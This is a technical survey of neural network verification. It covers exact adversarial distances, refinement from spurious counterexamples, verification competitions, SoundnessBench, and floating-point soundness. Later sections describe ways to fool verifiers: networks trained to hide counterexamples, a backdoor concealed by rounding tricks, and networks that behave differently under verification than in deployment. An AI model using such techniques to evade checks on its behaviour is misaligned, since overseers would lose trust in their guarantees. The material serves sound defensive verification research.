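Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used Reluplex to find the nearest adversarial examples for a small classifier of MNIST digits. The network had fewer than 100 ReLUs, 24 in each layer, and an accuracy of 97%. For a given image and a chosen wrong class, the search went as follows:

1. The Carlini–Wagner attack finds an image that the network puts in the wrong class. Its distance from the original is the first upper limit, and the lower limit starts at zero.
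2. Reluplex looks for such an image within a distance halfway between the two limits.
3. If it finds one, the upper limit drops to that image's distance. If it proves that none exists, the lower limit rises to the halfway distance.
4. The last two steps repeat until the limits are less than 0.001 apart.

On the two-input network with c = 1.5 and the original input (0, 0), suppose the attack finds an adversarial example at (0.9, 0). Reluplex proves that there is none within 0.45 or within 0.675, then finds one within 0.7875. The distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is 0.75, is therefore bounded between 0.675 and 0.7875, and seven more halvings would narrow the gap to less than 0.001. Starting from a good attack saves queries, and each query can take hours.

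The researchers took ten images and searched for an adversarial example in each of the nine wrong classes, which gave 90 searches. They ran these searches on an ordinarily trained network and on one trained on adversarial examples. They measured distance both as the largest change to any pixel, as in most of this report, and as the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Reluplex did not support absolute values, so they wrote |x| as ReLU(2x) − x. This added 784 ReLUs, one per pixel, to a network with fewer than 100.

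| Training | Distance measure | Searches finished, of 90 | Average distance, attack | Average distance, exact | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | largest pixel change | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | sum of changes | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial | largest pixel change | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial | sum of changes | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

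The average exact distances cover only the searches that finished, which were probably the easier ones. On the ordinary network, the average exact distance was 0.038 in the 38 finished cases. Over all 90 cases, the closest examples found before time ran out had an average distance of 0.061. A search that times out gives only a range for the exact distance, because Reluplex has found an example but not ruled out a closer one.

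Anyone can run the network on the image an exact solver returns to check that it is an adversarial example, but the claim that no closer one exists depends on the solver being correct.

Even a returned counterexample needs checking. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018), a later comparison on the ACAS Xu networks, reports that a rounding bug made Reluplex return spurious counterexamples for two safe networks. Katz and colleagues had counted 35 violations of the same property, so one or two of those may not be real.

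### How close attacks come

When distance was measured by the largest change to any pixel, the Carlini–Wagner attack found examples within about 12% of the true minimum distance on average. But in many cases, the nearest example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack had found. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, it was 21% to 47% closer, depending on the wrong class.

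The exact examples also helped to explain these failures. In the worst cases, gradient descent first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and then settled in a local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues took a small step from the original image towards the exact example and started the attack there, it converged to that example. Small steps in random directions did not help much. Without the exact example, they could not have known which direction to try, or even that the attack had missed a closer adversarial example.

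A small error in distance can also make an attack fail completely at a fixed radius. If the nearest adversarial example is at distance 0.038 and the closest one the attack finds is at 0.042, the attack fails at ε = 0.04, although the network is unsafe at that radius.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, made a much larger comparison, with about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained nine small networks per dataset, of 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. For each image they ran six attacks, tried random noise as a seventh method, and kept the nearest adversarial example they found. They then computed the exact minimum distance with the mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues. The experiment took about 45,000 core-hours.

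The best attack distance was on average 4.09% longer than the exact minimum on MNIST and 2.21% longer on CIFAR-10. Faster attack settings did about as well (4.65% and 2.04%) and took about eight hours on one desktop computer. The error was below 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store, in 98% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 80% on MNIST.

The errors were also predictable, with a straight-line fit from the attack distance to the exact distance explaining at least 99% of the variation on both datasets. Marro and Lombardi suggest estimating robustness with strong attacks, corrected for their usual overestimate, where proofs take too much computation. The corrected estimate doesn't prove that an image has no adversarial example closer than the estimate. If an attack finds an example at 0.104 and attacks typically overshoot by 4%, the estimate is 0.100, but the image could still have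 an adversarial example at 0.09.

These averages have two limitations. The networks were weak, and even the ordinarily trained ones classified at most 56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The averages also leave out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases that the exact solver failed to finish, and attacks may well do worse on the cases that are hardest to solve.

Still, the result helps to interpret the ratios Salman and colleagues found on MNIST, where the attack distance was 1.5 to 5 times the certified distance. If attacks were only a few per cent off on those networks too, the relaxation caused nearly all of the gap, and the true distance was close to the attack distance.

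### Whether adversarial training increased the distance

Attacks alone cannot show that a defence works, because the defence may only make adversarial examples harder for those attacks to find. Carlini and colleagues therefore tested adversarial training using exact distances to the nearest adversarial example. In the 35 cases where Reluplex finished its search on both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network, the average distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2.

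After adversarial training, the distance at which the attack found adversarial examples rose from 0.042 to 0.18. The attack's average error was about 12% on both networks, so the training had not just made adversarial examples harder for the attack to find. But in 7 of the 35 cases, the nearest adversarial example was closer after training, by 12.8% on average.

The researchers describe this as the first proof that a defence not designed for proofs had increased robustness. The proof covers 35 pairs of image and wrong class on one tiny network, so it doesn't show that the same training works on a large one. For these pairs, it does rule out a weak attack as the explanation for the improvement.

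Reluplex finished 81 searches on the adversarially trained network, compared with 38 on the other network, even though it had to search larger regions. To find out why, the researchers counted the ReLUs that switched between the original image and the adversarial example, and found no significant difference between the networks. Tjeng and colleagues found that the number of ReLUs that are unstable across the whole region determines solving time, but comparing two points doesn't show that number.

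### One answer for a safe and an unsafe network

The triangle relaxation gives the two-input network a negative margin bound both when c = 2.5, where the network is safe, and when c = 1.5, where it is unsafe. In both cases, a solver can return the input (1, 0). Running the network on this input proves the c = 1.5 network unsafe, because that network misclassifies it. The c = 2.5 network classifies it correctly, but this does not prove the network safe on other inputs. A verifier that skips this check, or that computes a bound without recovering an input, returns "unknown" for both networks.

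A spurious counterexample is not evidence that the network is safe either. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and the correct class scores 0.5 while the rival scores ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. The triangle relaxations of the two ReLUs together allow a rival score of 1 at every x, so the relaxed margin can be −0.5 at any of them. If the solver returns x = 0, the counterexample is spurious because the real margin there is 0.5, but x = 1 is still an adversarial example because the real margin there is −0.5.

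Splitting on the first ReLU finds the adversarial example. In the half with x ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs x and the triangle relaxation limits the second ReLU's output to at most (1 − x)/2, so the relaxed rival score is (1 + x)/2. This score is highest at x = 1, where running the network gives a margin of −0.5.

Without exact answers, researchers also have trouble telling whether a defence has helped. With c = 1.5, the triangle relaxation certifies the two-input network for every ε below 0.5. If an attack finds an adversarial example at (0.9, 0), the true distance could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. Suppose a defence raises c to 1.7, and the same attack finds (0.88, 0) on the new network. The certified distance has risen to 0.57, but the attack distance has fallen, so the true distance is now between 0.57 and 0.88. Because the two ranges overlap, researchers can't tell from them which network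 is more robust. The exact distances are 0.75 for the first network and 0.85 for the second, so the defence did help.

### Refinement from spurious counterexamples

When a verifier finds a spurious counterexample, it can make its approximation more precise and try again. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella applied this idea to neural networks in 2010. The blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016) describes their method and its main test, a network that predicts the position of a robot arm's tip from its six joint angles. The network had three hidden neurons and was trained on 141 examples. It was considered safe if its output always stayed within given limits.

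Their program replaced the network with an approximate one, built so that if the approximate network is safe, the real one is safe too. It then used a general-purpose solver to look for an input that gives an unsafe output. When the solver found one, the program ran the real network on it. If the real output was also unsafe, the search ended. Otherwise the program made the approximation finer and repeated the search.

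Pulina and Tacchella called this counterexample-triggered refinement, because the counterexample determines only when the program refines the approximation. A parameter sets how much finer the approximation becomes, regardless of which input caused the failure. Counterexample-guided refinement instead uses the spurious input to decide which part of the approximation to change.

They also added spurious counterexamples to the training data and trained the network again. The new network's outputs stayed closer to the safe range. The original network took less than a second to train, so retraining was easy, but according to the blog post, the approach is probably impractical for networks that take days to train.

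Later methods make the network smaller instead of relaxing each neuron. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) describes a way to merge neurons so that the smaller network's output is at least as high as the original's for every input. If the smaller network cannot reach a forbidden score, neither can the original. The merged neuron's outgoing weight is the sum of the original outgoing weights, and each incoming weight is the highest or lowest of the originals, depending on how the neurons affect the output. Before merging, the procedure in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) splits each hidden neuron into up to four, grouped by whether the outgoing weights are positive or negative and whether increasing the neuron's value raises or lowers the output. It then merges neurons only within a group.

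For example, let p and q be two pixels between 0 and 1. The correct class scores 1.5 and the rival scores

ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − p).

The rival score is at most 1, so the network is safe. Raising either ReLU raises the rival score, so the verifier can merge them. For each pixel, the larger of the two incoming weights is 1, and the outgoing weights add up to 2, which gives

2·ReLU(p + q).

This is never below the original rival score, because p and q cannot be negative. But it reaches 4 at (1, 1), above 1.5, so the solver reports a counterexample. The real rival score at (1, 1) is 0, so the counterexample is spurious, and the verifier has to split the merged neuron. In a large network, the verifier would undo one merge at a time and might finish while most neurons are still merged. At worst, it undoes them all and has to verify the original network after spending time on the smaller ones.

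Proofs of safety are harder to check than counterexamples, since no single run of the network can confirm them. Some verifiers therefore write out a proof that a separate program can check. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) combines this with merging neurons to make a smaller network. Its algorithm accepts a counterexample from the smaller network only after checking that it also works on the original.

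### Neurify

Neurify, the verifier that Wang, Pei and colleagues developed in 2018, uses the relaxation to search for both proofs and counterexamples. It computes linear bounds on the scores, then uses a linear-programming solver to look for an input that violates the property in the relaxed network. If there is none, the property holds for the real network too. Otherwise the solver returns a candidate, and Neurify runs the real network on it. If the candidate doesn't violate the property there, Neurify picks the unstable ReLU with the largest estimated influence on the output, splits it into its two cases, and repeats the procedure for each.

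In Pulina and Tacchella's terms, the counterexample triggers the refinement but doesn't guide it, because the choice of ReLU doesn't depend on the candidate. Each candidate is still a chance to find a real violation.

The table shows results for 100 random images on a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, with a one-hour limit per image. Radii are in pixel-value steps, out of 255.

| ε | Proven safe | Counterexample found | Undecided | Undecided with the relaxation alone |
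|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 98 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 98 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 93 | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| 5 | 86 | 2 | 12 | 58 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 90 | 100 |
| 15 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 25 | 0 | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Neurify left the most images undecided at ε = 10. At smaller ε, most images were safe by a wide enough margin for the bounds to prove it, and at larger ε, adversarial examples became common enough for the solver to find them. The 90 images undecided at ε = 10 probably include both safe images whose margin was too small for a proof and unsafe images whose adversarial examples were hard to find.

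The relaxation alone settled no image at ε = 10 or above, so all 55 counterexamples at ε = 25 came from splitting ReLUs and testing new candidates. At ε = 5, splitting cut the undecided images from 58 to 12, mostly by proving more of them safe.

The results followed the same pattern for a network with more than 10,000 ReLUs that steers a car. The property to verify was that the steering angle should not change by more than 30 degrees. With changes of up to 1 out of 255 per pixel, Neurify proved five of ten random photographs safe and timed out on the other five. With changes of up to 2, it proved one safe, found violations in two and timed out on seven. With changes of up to 8, it found violations in all ten.

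The researchers also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on 60 cases in which Neurify had found violations on fully connected MNIST networks. With 20 random starting points per case, the attack found violations in 47% of them. This figure isn't comparable to the 12% error that Carlini and colleagues measured, which is based on how far away the attack's example is rather than whether it falls within a fixed radius. The test used only cases that Neurify had solved, so it doesn't measure how many violations the attack could find that Neurify missed.

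### Splitting where the relaxation went wrong

The 2026 method of Li and colleagues chooses each split by the triangles' errors at the spurious input. They considered three ways to obtain this input. Solving a linear program would give the relaxation's exact worst point, but it is too slow for thousands of branches on a GPU. An attack is faster, but if it fails, it returns an input on which the property holds, which does not show where the relaxation fails. They therefore use the input that minimises the linear bound, which α,β-CROWN has already computed.

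Their results were mixed. The table compares the average number of branches for their rule with the averages for BaBSR, which estimates each split's benefit, and FSB, which tries the most promising splits before choosing one.

| Networks | BaBSR | Split chosen from the spurious input | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10, Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 |
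| MNIST, convolutional | 911 | 996 | 651 |

On the Deep network, the new rule was also the fastest, averaging 7.1 seconds compared with 9.8 for BaBSR and 10.3 for FSB. On the Wide network it was the slowest on average, but it was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of the problems, so a few very hard ones account for its high average.

Measuring the triangles' errors at the centre of the region instead of at the spurious input raised the average number of branches from 52,884 to 79,847 on the Wide network, but only from 8 to 11 on the Deep network. So the spurious input helped, but on the Deep network most of the improvement came from the other parts of the rule.

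### Searching a convex set inside the region

Relaxation replaces a network's behaviour with a larger convex set. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) instead searched a smaller one. They ran the network on the original image and searched only the inputs that activate exactly the same ReLUs. These inputs form a convex set on which the network is linear, so a linear program finds the nearest one that the network puts in a chosen wrong class.

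Any input found by solving the program for one fixed ReLU pattern is a real adversarial example, because the program represents the network exactly under that pattern. Closer adversarial examples may exist under other patterns, so the distance it gives is at least the true minimum and can be far above it. If the program finds no adversarial example, there may still be some in the rest of the region.

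Both outcomes occur on the two-input network with c = 1.5. At the original input (0.5, 0.1), both ReLUs are active and the margin is 1.5 − 2·x1, so the program finds that adversarial examples begin at x1 = 0.75, an exact distance of 0.25. At (−0.5, 0.1), where PGD also got stuck, both ReLUs are inactive and the program finds no adversarial example.

The restriction makes the search quick. For LeNet, a classifier of MNIST digits, the search took about 1.5 seconds per image. The researchers started with most constraints left out of the linear program and added only those that the current solution violated. Without this shortcut, the search took more than two minutes. They also tried only one wrong class per image, the one with the second-highest score.

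They compared their search with an older attack, L-BFGS, by counting the test images for which each found an adversarial example that changed no pixel by more than 20 out of 255. They then trained LeNet further, in two rounds, on the adversarial examples from each method.

| Network | Accuracy | Adversarial examples found by L-BFGS | Found by the restricted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% |
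| Trained further on L-BFGS examples | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Trained further on restricted-search examples | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Training on L-BFGS examples cut the number of vulnerable images by a quarter when L-BFGS was also used to measure vulnerability. When the restricted search was used instead, there was almost no improvement, which suggests that the network had learned to resist that particular attack. Training on examples from the restricted search lowered the number of vulnerable images under both measures, but Bastani and colleagues could not prove that the nearest adversarial examples had moved further away. Carlini and colleagues later proved this for their small network.

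An adversarial example must also stay misclassified when it is saved as an image. A linear program can return a pixel value of 130.4, but image files store whole numbers, and rounding often made the classification correct again. When producing training examples, the researchers therefore required the wrong class to win by at least 3.0 points, which removed the problem.

The method also worked on a 23-layer CIFAR-10 network with 91% accuracy, which was far too large for the exact solvers of the time. It took 10 to 15 seconds per image and found adversarial examples within a distance of 20 out of 255 for 61.5% of the test images. This is a lower bound on the true share, and the search cannot show that any of the remaining images is safe.

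## Proofs that missed a counterexample: SoundnessBench

If a verifier wrongly reports "falsified", anyone can find the error by running the network on the input it returned. A wrong "verified" comes with no such input, so the error goes unnoticed until somebody finds an adversarial example in the region. Proofs matter most where attacks find nothing, and in those cases the attacks can't reveal that a proof is false.

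Marabou made this mistake in the 2023 competition. It reported a proof for every problem in a set of vision transformers, and no participant found a counterexample to any of the problems, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound. Marabou had computed bounds in the style of DeepPoly and then passed the problem to Gurobi. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) explains that Gurobi can answer "infeasible", meaning that no counterexample exists, on problems that should have one. ACT's 200 proofs from 2026 concern the same problem set, and no rival has contradicted those either.

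### Scoring claims that nobody can check

VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. It counts "verified" as correct unless another tool submits a valid counterexample. A tool that reports a violation has to prove it, because a single input is enough to do so. Proving safety would take a full proof, which the rules don't yet require.

Suppose a tool cannot solve a problem but reports "verified" anyway. If a rival submits a counterexample with probability p, the guess earns 10 − 160p points on average, which is positive when p is below 1/16. If the proposers have removed from the problem set every image that an attack can break, p may be close to zero. A negative total for a problem set counts as zero in the overall ranking, so once a tool's total reaches zero, further wrong answers don't lower its ranking.

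SobolBox, a 2026 entrant from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, answers "verified" without a proof. It samples inputs, improves the most promising ones by local search, and gives that answer if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still received credit for 204 of them, mostly on networks with two to five inputs, and only two penalties in the whole competition.

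Both penalties came from the 21 image-generator problems. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled 20 of them, eight by proof. SobolBox got credit for nine proofs, so it apparently earned full points for "verifying" the problem that neither leading tool could settle.

Claims of violation are not treated as leniently. Agate, another new tool, scored zero overall. A last-minute bug made it submit invalid counterexamples, which probably account for most of its 955 penalties.

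### How to hide a counterexample

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to misclassify inputs they had chosen, while making those inputs very hard for attacks to find. Any verifier that reports a proof for a region containing one of these inputs is wrong, and the researchers can show why by pointing to the input, without using another verifier.

PGD can miss a counterexample even in a network with one input x between −1 and 1. Let the network's margin be 1 − 1.01·B(x), where B is a narrow tent built from three ReLUs. B equals 1 at x = 0.99 and falls to 0 at a distance of 0.001 on either side. The margin is −0.01 at the top of the tent and exactly 1 outside it, so PGD makes progress only if it starts on the tent, as one random start in a thousand does. If a network had ten inputs and the tent were equally narrow in each, the chance of starting on it would be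 one in 10^30.

Zhou and colleagues let training produce such dips. For each network, they proceeded as follows:

1. Draw 20 random inputs of 10, 25 or 75 values between −1 and 1, give each a random label from two classes, and make sure that their perturbation regions do not overlap.
2. In ten of the regions, plant a point near a corner by moving every value up or down by 98% to 100% of ε, which was 0.2 or 0.5.
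3. Train the network to put the planted points in the wrong class, but stop pushing once the wrong class leads by 0.01.
4. At the same time, train it to classify correctly whatever PGD finds in all 20 regions.
5. Attack the finished network with 1,000 PGD runs of 5,000 steps each, and with a second, combined attack called AutoAttack. Discard every planted point whose region an attack breaks.

The ten regions without planted points are there so that developers cannot assume that every problem is unsafe.

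The third and fourth steps work against each other, so the researchers made two adjustments to combine them. First, they capped the wrong class's lead, because a large lead would give attacks a slope to follow. When they removed the cap on one type of network, on average at most 1.2 of the ten planted points stayed hidden, compared with 5.8 to 10 with the cap. Second, they trained on the PGD results of the last 300 rounds at once, because training on the newest attack alone kept undoing the effect of earlier rounds and left no planted point hidden.

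The finished collection has 26 networks, including convolutional networks and small transformers, and 206 of the 260 planted points survived the attacks. On two networks the researchers examined, the planted points were on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 from the nearest correctly classified input.

### False proofs from established verifiers

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on these networks with a limit of 100 seconds per problem. They tested α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each once splitting ReLUs and once splitting the input region, and the 2023 and 2024 versions of Marabou. The table gives the number of false proofs for each network where at least one tool reported any.

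| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN, splitting ReLUs / inputs | NeuralSAT, splitting ReLUs / inputs | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, ε = 0.5 | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

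α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same two networks because both compute bounds with the same software library, auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer slides a window over the image and replaces the values inside with their mean. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. In these networks it did not, so the library silently bounded a different network. Average pooling is a weighted sum and needs no convex relaxation at all, so the mistake lay in code that most people would consider the easy part. The library's developers have since fixed it.

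The shared bug also weakens the cross-checking between tools that the competition relies on, because two tools that use the same library can produce the same false proof. SuperSimple, the 2026 baseline that stops without splitting, also uses auto_LiRPA.

Marabou's developers suspected that its connection to Gurobi's quadratic solver was at fault, but nobody had found the exact cause. The 2024 version produced no false proofs, though it no longer supported these transformers. PyRAT, which did not support them either, also produced none.

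Finding no false proofs is weaker evidence of soundness when a verifier seldom proves anything. On the network with three convolutional layers, no tool proved more than 20% of the ordinary problems. To measure how sensitive the test is, Zhou and colleagues deliberately made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT unsound by shrinking the input region and all the neuron ranges by a fixed percentage. Shrinking by 3% already excludes every planted counterexample, since those use at least 98% of ε. Yet on the four networks tested, the first false proof appeared only at reductions of 26% to 50%, depending on the network. The verifiers were already unsound at smaller reductions, but their bounds were probably still too loose to produce a false proof.

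In a second sabotage test, the verifiers discarded a random share of the cases created in each round of splitting. No false proof appeared until this share reached 38% to 45%. SoundnessBench therefore catches large errors, such as an unsupported layer, better than small ones.

### The 2026 competition version

VNN-COMP 2026 included a new SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed. It has 60 problems on two ReLU networks, one plain and one with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

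| Tool | Proven safe | Counterexample found | Penalties | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 530 | 100 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 440 | 83.0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 210 | 39.6 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 140 | 26.4 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 140 | 26.4 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 110 | 20.8 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | −930 | 0 |

The score is a tool's points as a percentage of the best tool's. α,β-CROWN answered 59 problems correctly, six more than Vibecheck, but lost first place because its one penalty cancelled the points from 15 correct answers. Its own team had designed the problem set. Without the penalty, it would have had 590 points, and Vibecheck would have scored 89.8.

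The penalties were not necessarily for false proofs, because Ladner and colleagues count wrong proofs together with invalid and missing counterexamples. Their summary doesn't separate them for this set. Five tools proved exactly 14 problems safe, which suggests that the other 46 have counterexamples. If so, α,β-CROWN's penalty was for an unsafe problem, on which it either reported a proof or submitted an input that failed the check. The same uncertainty applies to NeuralSAT's eight penalties.

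A verifier that finds the planted point never reaches the stage that the benchmark is meant to test. In the original tests, verifiers found few of the hidden counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN with ReLU splitting found at most 17.5% for any type of network. In 2026 it found 45, although on different networks. Zhou and colleagues advise checking the planted points against every new attack and, if it finds them, training new networks with that attack in place of PGD.

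Another benchmark in the same competition was built with known answers. Edoardo Manino generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas and wrote each as a ReLU network, much as Katz and colleagues did in their hardness proof. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, answered all 100 correctly. SuperSimple received 14 penalties. Every input in a counterexample must be exactly 0 or 1, and SuperSimple may have received some of its penalties for inputs that were only close to those values.

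### How close a counterexample has to be

Before 2026, the organisers accepted counterexamples that fell outside the stated limits by up to a small fixed tolerance. This effectively widened the region being checked, which can turn a safe problem into an unsafe one. One tool could then correctly prove the original problem safe while another correctly found a violation of the widened one.

The 2026 rules therefore apply a tolerance only to the recomputed output, not to the input. The table shows the effect on the two-input network when one tool claims a violation and another reports a proof.

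| Score c of the correct class | Submitted input | Margin | Tool claiming a violation | Tool reporting a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | (1, 0) | −0.5 | +10 | −150 |
| 2.00005 | (1, 0) | 0.00005 | +10 | +10 |
| 2.00001 | (1.00001, 0) | −0.00001 | −150 | +10 |
| 2.5 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | −150 | +10 |

The second row is a near miss, which is not penalized under the rules. In the third row, the input does cause a misclassification, but it lies just outside the region, so it is not a counterexample to the problem as stated.

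Suppose c is 1.99999, so the network is unsafe by 0.00001, but the organisers' program rounds the margin at (1, 0) up to slightly above zero. Because near misses are excused, a tool that reports a proof still receives its 10 points, even though it is wrong.

### The proven network and the running network

A verifier without bugs can still prove something about a network that nobody runs. Most proofs concern a function of real numbers, whereas a deployed network rounds at every step. Single precision, a common format on GPUs, keeps about seven significant digits. Around 10^8, it can represent only every eighth whole number, so 10^8 + 1 rounds to 10^8. Now let a neuron add three terms:

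10^8 + 1 − 10^8.

Adding from left to right in single precision gives 0. Adding the two large terms first gives the exact answer, 1. Software libraries order the additions for speed, so the same network can behave differently on two machines.

In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of MIT used rounding errors to find counterexamples to robustness proofs for unmodified networks. They adjusted the brightness of an image until the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues could only just prove it robust. At a slightly different brightness, the verifier returned an adversarial example. Starting from that example, they searched nearby inputs within the proven region for one that the network misclassified because of rounding errors when it ran. They found such inputs for classifiers of digits and of small colour photographs. They also constructed a network that made an incomplete verifier report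 a false proof.

The first method works only when the margin is extremely close to zero, so it casts little doubt on images that a verifier comfortably proves safe. Zombori and colleagues showed in 2021 that a malicious designer can fool a verifier without a small margin. Their networks combine very large numbers with ordinary ones, as the three-term sum does, so that a term is lost in the verifier's arithmetic but still affects the real output. They used this to add a backdoor to a classifier, which lets a chosen pattern in the image change the prediction without the verifier detecting it. The large weights are easy to notice, but the researchers could disguise them by restructuring the network. Tiny random changes to the weights defeated this trick because the large numbers no longer cancelled, but the researchers suspected that other such tricks exist.

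*No Soundness in the Real World*, by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, argues that rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up does not protect the deployed network, even though the verifier's bounds then certainly contain the exact result. Suppose the correct class's score is the three-term sum and the rival's score is 0.5. A verifier that rounds this way in double precision, with about 16 digits, computes the sum as 1 and proves a margin of 0.5. A single-precision program that adds from left to right gets a margin of −0.5 for every input.

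Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, a guarantee about exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, a guarantee about the running program. Their test networks contain small detectors, similar to the three-term sum, whose output depends on the precision or order of the operations, so the network behaves well in the verifier's environment but badly in the one where it will run. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to this.

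They also argue that practical soundness takes far more computation. Ten terms can be added one after another in about 1.8 million orders, and each may round differently. A verifier could instead subtract a worst-case allowance that covers every order. For a sum of n terms in single precision, the rounding error is at most about n × 0.00000006 times the sum of the terms' absolute values. This gives roughly 36 for the three-term example, so the verifier would correctly not certify it. For a neuron with 784 inputs whose terms' absolute values sum to 10, the allowance is about 0.0005. That is small, but relaxed bounds magnify it as it passes through the later layers.

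Developers' guarantees are narrower than the word "sound" suggests. In the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the PyRAT team states that its tool maintains floating-point soundness. In 2026, when the team switched from a CPU-only machine to one with a GPU, it limited this claim to computation on the CPU.

### Proofs that another program can check

When a verifier writes out a proof, the program that checks it can be much simpler than the verifier. For the two-input network with c = 2.5, a proof consists of the three cases that branch and bound ended with, plus a few numbers for each. In the case where both ReLUs are active, the margin is 2.5 − 2·x1, so a counterexample would need

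2.5 − 2·x1 ≤ 0.

The verifier supplies the multiplier 2 for the limit x1 − 1 ≤ 0. The checker adds twice this limit to the condition above and gets 0.5 ≤ 0, which is impossible. Farkas's lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The checker rules out the other two cases in the same way and confirms that the three cases cover the whole square.

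Checking takes only multiplication and addition, so the checker can use exact fractions. It can also tolerate the verifier's rounding errors. If the verifier supplies 1.9999 instead of 2, the sum becomes 0.5001 − 0.0001·x1 ≤ 0. Since x1 is at most 1, the left side is at least 0.5, so the contradiction still holds. A bad multiplier can make the checker reject a true claim but cannot make the checker accept a false one.

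Isac and colleagues added such proofs to Marabou in 2022. On the ACAS Xu networks, they produced a proof in almost all cases with little extra running time. In 2023, Desmartin and colleagues wrote a checker for these proofs in Imandra, a system that computes with exact numbers and can prove properties of programs. They had begun to prove the checker correct.

Proofs get longer as networks grow. Even on small CIFAR-10 networks, a β-CROWN search can produce hundreds of thousands of branches. If a proof stored 500 multipliers for each of 100,000 final cases, it would contain 50 million numbers, or about 400 MB. Each triangle relaxation also depends on its neuron's bounds l and u, so the checker needs a proof of those bounds too. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer proposed a format that records little more than the tree of splits. This keeps the file small and lets different verifiers use the same checker,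 but the checker then has to bound every final case again.

Zhou and colleagues argue that proof production is tied to a specific verifier and cannot test most of the others, whereas any tool can run their benchmark. Ladner and colleagues list requiring proofs for "verified" answers as a longer-term goal of the competition.

Even a checked proof is reliable only if the checker reads the network correctly and checks the property the user meant. A checker that relied on the faulty version of auto_LiRPA would have accepted the false average-pooling proofs. The proof also applies only to exact arithmetic. A checker using fractions would confirm the margin of 0.5 for the three-term network, even though the single-precision program misclassifies every input.
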